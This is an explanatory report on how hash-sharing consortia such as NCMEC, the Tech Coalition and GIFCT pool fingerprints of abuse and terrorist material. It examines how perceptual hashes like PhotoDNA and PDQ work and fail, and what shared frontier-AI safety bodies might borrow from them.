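# Hash-Sharing Consortia as a Precedent for Shared AI Safety Bodies

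## The three bodies and the idea of copying them for AI

Hash-sharing consortia are organisations that let competing internet companies pool digital fingerprints of harmful material, so that each can recognise what the others have already found. The practice developed around child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and terrorist propaganda. Three organisations do much of the work: the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the Tech Coalition, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT).

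Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to build shared bodies for a similar reason. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards may well work on a rival's model too. The older consortia look like a useful precedent because they have years of practice and have made some instructive mistakes. But a fingerprint can only match material that someone has already identified, and many of the harms people fear from AI have no earlier copy. The question is therefore which parts of the older bodies carry over to AI (perhaps the reporting channels, alerts or membership rules) and which worked only because the material was already known.

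### Why rivals pool what they know

A company that deletes a video removes it only from its own service, and anyone who saved a copy can upload it to another site. In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. By the end of 2025, 90,772 entries in GIFCT's shared database carried the label for that attack, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. Some of these are probably the same clip fingerprinted by different methods, so the figure is not a count of distinct copies, but it gives an idea of how long companies can spend dealing with one recording.

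Offenders also spread a single crime over several services. They may approach a child on one, pass images on another and take payment through a third, so each company sees only a fragment. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* describes a case in which police investigating a man who was sharing abuse images contacted Meta. Meta's investigators found attempts to arrange paid meetings with minors, reported the case to NCMEC and shared what they had with other companies. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, then identified 18 accounts with links to suspected sales or purchases of CSAM, and Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. The case shows why one company's view is not enough, but the Tech Coalition picked it to show its system at its best, so it is little evidence of how often such cases occur.

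Companies still hesitate to share information with each other. Sending CSAM itself to a competitor would be a crime in most countries, privacy law limits what a company may disclose about its users, and firms don't like to show rivals how much abuse they host or how their detection works. AI developers have similar concerns. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the developers' own safety body, names fears of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability as things that quickly erode the value of sharing.

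Antitrust law may also discourage AI companies in the United States from sharing attack data. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* mentions a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and slow their improvement. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has called himself "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Both disputes grew out of talk of slowing development or setting common standards, not exchanges of attack data, so they bear on sharing only indirectly, but a cautious company lawyer may not make that distinction.

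The older bodies have not solved this problem. Practitioners who took part in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) described continuing, fundamental difficulties in sharing hash lists, tools and knowledge between hotlines, police and industry, even though almost nobody disputes the aim of child safety.

### Hashes, known items and signals

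Hashes made sharing tolerable. A hash is a short string of numbers computed from a file, and it lets a company recognise the file without anyone sending it. There are two main kinds. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar when somebody resizes, recompresses or lightly edits an image or video, so it is more useful against people who alter material to avoid detection.

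A known item is a piece of content that someone has already found, judged harmful and hashed. The hash doesn't show why the content was judged harmful, so that information has to come from labels attached to it. GIFCT reports that at the end of 2025, about 92% of the hashes in its database had a label for the type of content, such as glorification of terrorist acts, and about 13% had one for a particular attack. When a GIFCT member adds a hash to the database, other members can compare their own uploads with it. A match shows that the item, or something close to it, is on the list, and usually what type of content it was judged to be. Members then look at the content and decide what to do under their own rules.

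Even in child safety, where the precedent comes from, known items are only part of the problem. The Tech Coalition says previously unseen abuse is harder to detect, particularly now that offenders can generate images with AI. For such material, its members use classifiers, which estimate from past examples whether a new item is likely to be abusive and do not need an earlier copy of it. The number of members with an image classifier rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025.

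A hash is one kind of signal, which is any piece of information one company passes to another to help it find abuse. Other signals include web addresses, account identifiers and descriptions of attack patterns. The distinction matters for AI because a company can share signals about things it could never hash, such as a method of bypassing a model's safeguards through conversation.

### The organisations

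NCMEC, a private American non-profit founded in 1984, is the clearinghouse that receives reports from many companies and passes them to the authorities. Since 1998 it has done this through the CyberTipline. US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM there when they become aware of it, so companies deal with NCMEC whether or not they have joined any organization. NCMEC also holds a database of hashes of known CSAM. A joint project with the Tech Coalition, Meta, Google and the child-safety non-profit Thorn has hashed more than 784,000 videos for that database, 435,000 of them in 2025.

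A group of internet companies formed the Tech Coalition in 2006 as the industry's own child-safety association. It had 60 members at the end of 2025. Thirteen of them joined that year, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the image-generation company Stability AI. Its board consists of senior staff from member companies. Its members rely heavily on hash lists that other organizations keep. The Tech Coalition helps companies adopt the tools, runs working groups, and operates Lantern, a channel through which 31 companies shared nearly a million signals in 2025.

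GIFCT plays the same role for terrorist and violent extremist content as the other two bodies do for child abuse material, but its work is not backed by a legal duty to report. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube started it in 2017, and it has since become an independent non-profit. Member companies add hashes to a shared database and compare their own content against it. At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes and GIFCT had 39 member platforms. Seven platforms, including Anthropic, had joined that year, while X (formerly Twitter) had left to concentrate on its internal safety work.

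The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a non-profit based in Britain and founded in 1996, also holds hashes. Its analysts assess reports of suspected CSAM and work to have the material taken down. According to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*, they assessed 451,210 reports in 2025, confirmed 311,610 of them, and added 317,101 images and videos to the hash list. Twenty-two of the Tech Coalition's members match content against IWF data.

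The nearest AI counterpart is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the FMF had a mandate from the start to set up trusted channels for safety information between companies, governments and others. All its member firms signed the agreement in March 2025. Six companies take part in the sharing scheme (the four founders, Amazon and Meta), compared with 39 in GIFCT and 60 in the Tech Coalition.

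### Sharing, reporting and response

People who want AI companies to "share incidents" often mean quite different things. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief separated three kinds of sharing, on the grounds that a channel designed for one tends to handle the others badly. All three already exist in the older bodies.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
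| When | Continuously | After an event that meets set criteria | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | From company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Working example | GIFCT's hash-sharing database | NCMEC's CyberTipline | GIFCT's Incident Response Framework |

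The first pairing is close. Participation in GIFCT's database is voluntary, only GIFCT and members that have completed an information-sharing agreement can use it, and no user data passes between companies. The database depends on the kind of trust the FMF describes, since each member has to believe that the others add hashes with reasonable care.

The CyberTipline fits the second column well. A company reports because it has found a specific thing and the law requires it to, and the information flows mainly one way. But some of it comes back to companies through sharing, because hashes of the videos they report to NCMEC end up in the database they search against.

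The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues in its brief that companies will rationally limit what they share if taking part in a sharing forum exposes them to reporting duties. Child safety looks like a counterexample, because American services must report matches against a shared list and they go on matching. But a platform that reports CSAM is reporting a crime by one of its users, while an AI developer that discloses a weakness in its model is exposing a flaw in its own product, possibly to the people who could fine it. The FMF's worry may therefore be sound for AI even though reporting duties have not stopped hash-matching.

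Within the second column, the brief also separates serious incidents from near misses, false positives and other early warnings. These may matter for safety without being serious enough for a formal report, and the FMF would leave them to voluntary sharing. It argues that a very broad reporting duty would make serious cases harder to spot and discourage companies from mentioning small ones. The FMF's members have an interest in narrow duties, so its argument calls for some caution, but the point about volume applies to any clearinghouse, as does its reminder that a body able to receive reports may still lack the people to act on them.

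GIFCT's Incident Response Framework fits AI least well of the three. The FMF uses "incident response" mainly to mean the work of the affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff, with outside help where needed. GIFCT responds to physical attacks whose traces appear on many platforms at once. Its staff alert members, send them intelligence and, if the attacker has produced footage, open the database to hashes of it. Each platform handles its own containment. In 2025, GIFCT and its members shared information about 113 violent incidents and activated the framework for 14 of them. The AI equivalent would be alerting every developer to an attack in progress, which is narrower than what the FMF calls incident response.

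### Who has proposed the comparison

Hardly anyone has explicitly proposed copying the three bodies for AI. The comparison is mostly implicit, and people who design shared bodies for AI tend to name other models. The FMF's brief refers to aviation, nuclear energy and cybersecurity. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes industry-led sharing consortia among its options, along with an AI version of the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers through which other industries exchange threat information, but it refers generally to "other high-risk sectors". The closest thing to a textual link may be the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reproduces their wording, which covers information sharing on "trust and safety risks" as well as dangerous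 capabilities, and trust and safety is the industry's name for the departments that do hash-matching.

The link through membership is stronger. Five of the six companies in the FMF's sharing scheme (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have an employee on the Tech Coalition's board, and the sixth, Anthropic, is now a member of GIFCT. The AI safety staff at these companies may never have written about hash-sharing bodies, but they have colleagues who know how one works.

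The newest plan is for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). SAFA follows yet another model, which Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules and punishes firms that break them, whereas GIFCT pools data and leaves each decision to the member.

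*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial news site, lists SAFA's intended functions: support for outside testing before release, rules for how developers report safety incidents, ways of carrying out earlier voluntary promises, and accreditation of auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Critics feared that it would become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models.

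No launch of SAFA, or of any other new shared body for AI safety, was confirmed between October and early December 2026. What appeared instead were pledges and proposals for regulation:

- In November ten AI companies and six governments backed a "Paris call" that includes early warnings and collective responses to emerging threats. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta had not signed and that enforcement was unclear.
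- Australia's government announced that it would legislate for rapid, mandatory notification of incidents and a regulator to enforce it, though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the thresholds remain open.
- Three bills in the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
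- On 4 December executives from several large developers attended the London launch of the Dumfries House Principles, a set of industry-backed guidelines. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) mentions no organisation to carry them out.

In the FMF's terms, the Australian plan is incident reporting, and the American bills are mainly about testing and approval. The Paris call comes closest to sharing and response, but it is a declaration with no database or staff. The FMF's six-company scheme is still the main example of routine exchange between competing frontier developers to compare with GIFCT and the Tech Coalition.

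## How perceptual hashing recognises a known image or video

Websites routinely resize and recompress the pictures people upload, which stops a cryptographic hash from matching even when nobody has tried to disguise the picture. A perceptual hash is less affected by these changes because it describes how a picture looks instead of how its file is stored. This also means that two different pictures occasionally get similar hashes.

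GIFCT uses both perceptual and cryptographic hashes. Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, explained in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* that cryptographic hashes are still useful because they take less computing power to produce and search.

### From PhotoDNA to PDQ

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of known CSAM. A year earlier they had agreed on requirements for the tool with NCMEC, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. The tool had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, recognise at least 99% of abuse images, wrongly flag no more than one image in 50 billion, and reveal nothing identifiable about the picture. In 2023 the European Commission counted more than 150 organisations using PhotoDNA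 and repeated the one-in-50-billion figure as an estimate "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that estimate to a 2019 report by Farid, which doesn't explain where the figure came from.

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full method. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps from public information. The program converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it adds up how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically, which gives four numbers between 0 and 255. That makes 144 numbers, or 1,152 bits.

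PhotoDNA is free, but users must sign a licence. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, reports that the licence largely restricts PhotoDNA to organisations that deal directly with child abuse material. This limited its use against other content, though GIFCT's database includes PhotoDNA hashes.

In August 2019 Facebook released the source code of two of its own methods, PDQ for images and TMK+PDQF for video. PDQ was largely inspired by pHash, an older open-source method. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, said the release would help smaller developers and non-profits find abusive content and let different hash-sharing systems work together.

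PDQ's openness made it easier to check than PhotoDNA. Dalins and colleagues had a basic PDQ tool running in under twenty minutes and published results on real police material the same year. PhotoDNA had by then been in use for a decade, but outside researchers had little to work with until someone leaked a compiled copy. Athalye, who tried to reconstruct images from PhotoDNA hashes, dates the leak to around the time in 2021 when people found flaws in a similar tool from Apple.

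### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

PDQ produces a hash in five steps, which Hypha's *Similarity at scale* illustrates with a worked picture:

1. The program shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and drops the colour, keeping one brightness value per pixel.
2. It blurs the result and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 brightness values.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a mixture of wave patterns.
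4. It keeps the 256 numbers (16 by 16) that belong to the broadest patterns and throws away the rest.
5. It finds the median of those numbers, then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The third step does most of the work. Any grid of brightness values is a sum of wave patterns, from wide bands of light and dark to fine ripples, and each pattern has a coefficient that measures how strongly it is present. If f(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 63, the coefficient for a pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down is, apart from a scaling factor:

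c(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) · cos[π(2x + 1)u / 128] · cos[π(2y + 1)v / 128]

The sum runs over all 4,096 squares of the grid. Coefficients with small u and v capture the layout of the picture, such as a dark figure on the left and bright sky above. Compression mostly alters the fine detail, which is held in coefficients with large u and v that PDQ discards.

Comparing each coefficient with the median also makes the hash more stable. Raising the contrast multiplies all the coefficients and their median by roughly the same amount, so each coefficient stays on the same side of the median and the bits don't change. A picture of a blank wall also yields 256 bits, but they depend on tiny, meaningless differences. PDQ therefore gives each picture a quality score so that companies can leave out those with too little detail.

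### Hamming distance and the match threshold

To compare two hashes, a computer counts the positions at which they differ, which is called the Hamming distance. The strings 10110100 and 10011100 differ in the third and fifth places, so their distance is 2. For PDQ, the distance ranges from 0 to 256, and the documentation recommends treating two pictures as a match when it is 31 or less.

Dalins and colleagues used a threshold of 30, but this makes almost no difference. A PDQ hash of a reasonably detailed picture contains 128 ones and 128 zeros. If one hash has a 1 where another has a 0, the reverse must happen somewhere else, so distances are nearly always even.

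The threshold of 31 looks extremely safe against chance matches if hashes behave like random strings. Two random 256-bit strings differ at each bit independently with probability ½, so they differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A distance of 31 is about 12 standard deviations below that average, and two random strings would come that close roughly once in 10³⁷ comparisons.

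Photographers keep using the same layouts, so real pictures are not random. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training AI models, used pHash to find duplicates. Pictures of different objects, each centred on a white background, got similar hashes because they shared a layout. At 64 bits, pHash is much coarser than PDQ, but Dalins and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in PDQ. Some bits favoured 1 or 0, particularly in the abuse images, and they suspected that the cause was recurring compositions, much as passport photos all show a head and shoulders against a flat background. If bits favour one value or tend to change together, 256 of them carry less information than 256 coin tosses, so the calculation above is far too optimistic.

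### Video and documents

The simplest way to hash a video is to hash its frames. Meta does this with vPDQ, which treats two videos as a match if they share enough similar frames.

TMK+PDQF also takes account of timing. It converts the video to 15 frames per second and computes PDQ's coefficients for each frame, but skips the last step that turns them into ones and zeros. A plain average over all frames gives a one-kilobyte summary. A 256-kilobyte set of weighted averages also records how the pictures change over time. To compare two videos, the software checks the short summaries first, and checks the longer records only if the summaries' similarity reaches 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1. The longer records must also reach 0.7 for the videos to match. The full hash is about 8,000 times as large as PDQ's, which matters to a small company that has to store and search millions of them.

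By 2023, GIFCT had also begun to hash PDFs, mainly attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. According to Thorley, it used a text hash that produces similar values for similar wording. The database then held only about 200 distinct such items, and GIFCT had no method for hashing audio.

### How often harmless pictures match

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, Apple's 96-bit method, on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They had no access to CSAM, and chose faces because CSAM often contains them and because people keep many pictures of faces on their phones. Neither method produced any false matches on a comparison set of photographs without people.

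Faces gave much worse results. In NeuralHash, 30 of the 96 bits took the same value more than 65% of the time. Hashing about 70,000 photographs was enough to find two different faces with exactly the same hash, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need around 280 trillion. Apple reproduced the findings.

Microsoft hasn't disclosed the threshold it uses for PhotoDNA, so the researchers took two values from earlier work, 150 and 175. These measure the distance between two lists of 144 numbers and aren't comparable to PDQ's threshold of 31 bits. The researchers found one false match at 150 and 32 at 175. They estimate that for faces, PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits are equivalent to only about 34 truly random bits at a threshold of 150 and 29 at 175.

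They conclude that PhotoDNA misses the one-in-50-billion target by many orders of magnitude, but this depends on how they count false positives. Their false-positive rate is the share of images that collide with any other image in the collection, so it rises as the collection grows. The 202,599 photographs form about 20 billion pairs, and one false match in 20 billion comparisons is not far from one in 50 billion.

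The 2008 requirement, however, seems to concern images, and a company compares each image with a whole list. If the list held a million portraits and the same rate applied, about one harmless portrait in 20,000 would match something. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single pair of photographs from a collection of very similar portraits, and real uploads are much more varied. But it suggests that the official figure overstates accuracy for pictures of faces.

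### Why rare material makes matches less reliable

Recall is the share of listed items that a matcher finds, and precision is the share of its matches that are correct. If the material it looks for is rare enough, even a very accurate matcher can have such low precision that most of its matches are false alarms.

Suppose, for illustration, that people upload a billion pictures, the matcher finds 90% of listed items, and it wrongly flags one harmless picture in ten million.

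| | One upload in a million is a listed item | One upload in a hundred million is a listed item |
|---|---|---|
| Listed items uploaded | 1,000 | 10 |
| Listed items found | 900 | 9 |
| False matches | about 100 | about 100 |
| Precision | 90% | about 8% |

The matcher performs equally well in both columns. Precision drops sharply because the number of real matches falls while the number of false ones stays the same. A company with little abuse on its service should therefore expect a larger share of its matches to be wrong than a company with a lot, even if both use the same software and list. This doesn't account for correct matches to items that should never have been listed.

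Longer lists make it harder to keep false matches down, since each upload has more chances to match by accident. With 2.4 million hashes on the list, about as many as GIFCT holds, a false-match rate of one in ten million uploads would require an error rate of about one in 24 trillion for each comparison. (GIFCT's hashes come from several methods, so no single upload hash faces all of them.)

How much a precision of 8% matters depends on what happens after a match. A reviewer could check all 109 matches in the second column in a morning. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a review of ways to trace and verify media, recommends manual review for this reason, and because people can attack perceptual hashes. The 100 false matches are much more serious if a match automatically closes an account or sends a report to the police.

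The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer searching billions of conversations for a handful of serious attempts to build a weapon. The developer's problem is probably worse, because a classifier that judges new text is unlikely to get close to one false alarm in ten million.

### Ordinary edits

Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images and TMK+PDQF on 3,366 videos, all of them abuse material from ten Australian investigations. They altered each file in several ways and checked whether it still matched the original. Converting an image to another format had almost no effect, with 99.96% of the copies staying within a distance of 30 from the original's hash and about 95% having exactly the same hash. Added text seldom caused a miss. Thumbnails also matched well unless they were very small. A large, opaque logo caused PDQ to miss just over half the images, though this was meant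 as an extreme test.

PDQ did badly with cropping and rotation, which move everything in the picture. Companies can compute extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions, but to catch cropped images they would need a threshold near 60, which would let in many more false matches. TMK+PDQF recognised every video after a change of format or bitrate, but its performance dropped quickly when the testers cropped the picture or made other heavy changes.

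PhotoDNA has much the same strengths and weaknesses. Steinebach tested it on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, which are hard to tell apart. At a threshold of 100, stricter than the two that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tried, PhotoDNA still recognised about 90% of the recompressed copies. Even slightly cropped copies needed a looser threshold. *CaseLinker* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing child-abuse reports, lists cropping among the changes that PhotoDNA withstands, but that claim is too strong given Steinebach's results.

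Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also measured how often PhotoDNA misses a match. Their collection of faces contained at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and PhotoDNA missed 24% of them at the stricter threshold and 18% at the looser one, against a target of no more than 1%. However, they counted some separate photographs of the same person in a "very close pose" as near-duplicates, so the miss rate for real copies is probably lower.

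If an image circulates in many versions and matching misses one, a company may still find that version by other means and add its hash to the list. This is probably one reason the Christchurch recording has so many entries in GIFCT's database.

### Deliberate attacks

Steinebach distinguishes robustness to the changes that normal processing makes from security against people trying to fool the software. Designers of perceptual hashes have often aimed only at robustness. An attacker may want to disguise a listed picture so that it no longer matches, or to alter a harmless picture so that it does.

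Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) attacked PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash with 100 photographs and reached a fairly reassuring verdict in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They assumed an attacker who could see the hashes but not how the software computed them, had a limited number of attempts, and could do only limited damage to the picture. No attack forced a close match with a chosen hash. The best evasion rates were 1% for PDQ, 28% for NeuralHash and 92% for PhotoDNA.

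The study describes all three methods as notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with a 92% evasion rate. The 1% rate for PDQ may also be too low, because the study counted an evasion as successful only if at least 30% of the bits changed, or about 77 of PDQ's 256. At the recommended threshold, a picture stops matching once 32 bits have changed, so more of the altered pictures may have escaped detection. Earlier studies with looser limits on the attacker had reported evasion rates of 73% for PDQ and 90% for PhotoDNA.

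Madden and colleagues also tried defending against attacks by randomly flipping some of the bits in each hash. This cut their best result against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%, but it also pushes the hashes of genuine copies further from the listed hash.

In March 2026, *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) considerably weakened the case for PhotoDNA. It gave the first mathematical description of a function whose output was identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. The researchers used this description to force and evade matches in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. The paper is a preprint, but CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use.

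These results don't contradict those of Madden and colleagues, whose attacker didn't know the method. Together they suggest that PhotoDNA depended on secrecy more than its users may have realised. PDQ never had that protection because anyone can read its code. A shared body for AI that adopted a common detection tool would also have to choose whether to keep it secret. Secrecy would slow attackers down, but it would also keep out researchers who might find the tool's faults before attackers do.

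Forced matches are probably easier to manage than evasion, because a picture that evades the match isn't sent to a reviewer. A reviewer who opens a forced match can see that the picture is harmless and dismiss it, provided the review happens before the user suffers any consequences.

Attackers might also try to reconstruct a picture from its hash. GIFCT's *What is the hash-sharing database?* (2022) said that hashes "cannot be easily reverse engineered". A year later Thorley acknowledged signs that AI could do this with some methods. Madden and colleagues trained models to rebuild pictures from their hashes and had some success with PhotoDNA, but only for handwritten digits and faces. The faces were not recognisable, and the models failed on more varied photographs. Deryck and colleagues recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA hashes.

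Steinebach rightly asks how much of such a reconstruction comes from the hash and how much from the training data. A model trained only on faces will draw a face from any input. Still, PhotoDNA's designers had promised that a hash would reveal nothing identifiable, and the newer results are a reason to keep lists of CSAM hashes away from the public.

### End-to-end encryption

A company can only hash a picture it can see. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the company has nothing to compare with the list.

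The British government and the European Union have proposed client-side scanning as a way round this, with the user's phone computing the hash before it encrypts the picture. In 2021 Apple designed NeuralHash for such a system, which would have checked photographs being uploaded to iCloud. An account would have needed about 30 matches before anyone at Apple could look at the pictures and decide whether to report the user. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. The 30-match threshold would have prevented many false accusations, but perhaps fewer than it seems, because people often keep dozens of similar photographs and one false match may come with others.

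Scanning on the phone makes the weaknesses of perceptual hashing more serious. Software that runs on everyone's device can't stay secret, so attackers will have the kind of knowledge that Deryck and colleagues used. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Jois and colleagues, 2021) concluded that existing perceptual hashes were probably not robust enough for encrypted services. The scale would also be larger, with billions of private pictures to check every day. Critics fear that governments would extend the scanning from CSAM to political dissent. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider client-side scanning highly problematic even with a perfect hash, because of this risk of abuse.

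Most AI developers don't have this problem with their own chatbots, because the models run on servers where the company can read what people type. The nearest equivalent is a model that people download and run on their own computers. Its developer can't see the prompts or the answers, so it has nothing to match against a shared list.

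## How a shared hash database is filled, used and corrected

Perceptual hashing finds copies of whatever is on a list, including material that doesn't belong there. GIFCT depends on its members to keep such material out, because it can't see the content behind the hashes they submit.

### One video, two companies

Suppose a video-hosting company finds an execution video made by Islamic State. Its specialists decide that the video breaks the company's rules, then check it against GIFCT's taxonomy, the agreed criteria for what may enter the database. The criteria cover who produced the content, what terrorist or violent extremist behaviour it involves, and whether it is an image, a video, a PDF or a web address. A bystander's film of the same killing would not qualify, because the database only takes material made by terrorists or violent extremists. The taxonomy can be narrower than a member's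 own rules (GIFCT, 2022), so companies sometimes delete material that they cannot submit. Islamic State's own video qualifies, so the company hashes it and adds the labelled hash to the database.

When a company adds a hash, GIFCT counts the submission as the first response to it, so every entry starts with one response in its favour.

A second company, such as a file-storage service, uses the labels to choose which hashes to compare with its users' files. It might search for execution videos and ignore propaganda posters. When a user uploads the same video, the service's software finds the match and sends the file to a reviewer, who decides what to do under the service's own rules. The reviewer might leave the video up if it is part of a news report. The service can then record in the database whether it agrees with the label and with the decision to list the video.

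GIFCT never removes content itself, and members do not have to act on a new hash or a match. GIFCT says on its page about the database that it does not dictate how members use the hashes. This protects members' independence, but each member has to supply its own reviewers. If a company with few staff blocked every match automatically, the companies that had added the hashes would in effect decide what its users could post.

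Members don't have to use the database. At the end of 2025, GIFCT listed 23 companies and services that had connected to it or were doing so, some of which shared an owner. Until 2022, when GIFCT took over running the database from Meta, five non-member companies had access without having shown that they met GIFCT's membership criteria. GIFCT offered them continued access if they began applying for membership, and cut off those that declined.

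### What the totals count

GIFCT counts both hashes and "distinct items", which are clusters of content that looks identical or nearly identical to a person. These are its approximate totals:

| | Late 2022 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | 370,000 | 408,000 | 408,000 |
| Distinct images | 280,000 | 330,000 | 329,000 |
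| Distinct videos | 90,000 | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| Hashes per distinct item | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Hashes with feedback | 1.6% | 2% | 2% |

The database holds about six hashes for each distinct item, partly because it accepts several kinds of hash and partly because edited copies add their own. Six entries could come from two versions of a picture hashed by three methods or from six versions hashed by one. GIFCT's annual reports don't separate the two causes, so the ratio can't show how many altered copies are in circulation.

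The growth in 2025 is equally hard to interpret. The database gained about 123,500 hashes while the number of distinct items stayed the same. Members may have added new versions of items already on the list, or hashed old items by another method. They may also have removed about as many distinct items as they added. GIFCT gives 123,500 as both the number of hashes members added and the increase in the total, but those numbers would differ if members removed any hashes.

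Removals can be large. In June 2022, attackers in Udaipur, India, released a video of themselves killing a man. Later that year, hashes with the Udaipur label made up 10.27% of the database, or roughly 216,000 entries. By the end of 2025 there were 119,764. Entries for the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo, New York, fell from about 71,000 to 46,280. Members had reviewed their submissions, and GIFCT credited them in its 2024 annual report with removing hashes that were no longer needed. It didn't explain these two falls, and relabelling may account for part of them. Either way, the number of hashes is not a reliable measure of how much terrorist material exists.

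### How members correct each other

Since 2019, members have been able to say whether they agree with another company's hash. Everyone with access can see the response, but only the company that added the hash is likely to know exactly what content the hash represents. By late 2022, 34,014 hashes, representing about 9,000 distinct items, had at least one response besides the original submission.

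Members thought that 6% of the hashes that received feedback, about 2,000, fell outside the taxonomy. GIFCT warned against applying this rate to the whole database, because members don't choose hashes for feedback at random. The rate is too high if members mostly respond when something looks wrong, and too low if they mostly confirm well-known videos. GIFCT also reported that the disputed hashes made up 0.097% of the database, but that is an error rate only if every hash without feedback is correct.

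In one case, the system corrected a mistake as intended. A company questioned two hashes that another member had added. That member reviewed them and found that they belonged to a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit. It removed both hashes and re-examined other entries. As a precaution, it also removed any hash for which it no longer had the original content.

The same episode shows that correction depends heavily on someone noticing an error. At the end of 2025, about 98% of the hashes still had no recorded second opinion. Other companies may well have reviewed matches to many of these hashes and agreed with them, but the next company can't tell if they left no feedback.

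GIFCT tried a more systematic check in 2022, asking several members to review random samples of hashes they had submitted. The samples covered material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, footage from particular attacks, and hashes that another member had disputed. The members reported no significant quality problems. They found very few wrong labels and even fewer items outside the taxonomy, and said those items were all linked in some way to terrorism or violent extremism. Errors were slightly more common among hashes with feedback, which suggests that feedback helps find them.

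This is weak evidence of accuracy. The companies were checking their own earlier decisions, and GIFCT published neither the sample sizes nor the error rates. The companies also could not check some hashes because they had deleted the original content. Companies keep removed content for a limited time, partly in case a user appeals, and privacy law then generally requires them to delete it. GIFCT's policy is to keep the hash so that members can still recognise the content if someone uploads it again.

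A hash can therefore outlast the evidence for it. If a new copy turns up, a reviewer can judge that copy, but until then nobody can tell whether the hash belongs in the database. A member's departure creates a similar problem. X had access to the database at the end of 2024 but left GIFCT in 2025, so it is no longer a member on hand to answer questions about any hashes it submitted.

### The 2024 review

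In 2024 GIFCT set up a working group on the database, led by researchers from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) at the University of Maryland. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* describes a plan for about five meetings between April and October, including consultations with members and feedback sessions with outside experts. The group was to review the rules for inclusion, look for gaps and suggest what else the database should cover. Experts from six government and civil-society organisations took part, and the START team led the writing of a report on how members used the database and how well it worked. The review was not an audit of the database's accuracy, since GIFCT describes discussions with users and experts but no fresh inspection of the listed content.

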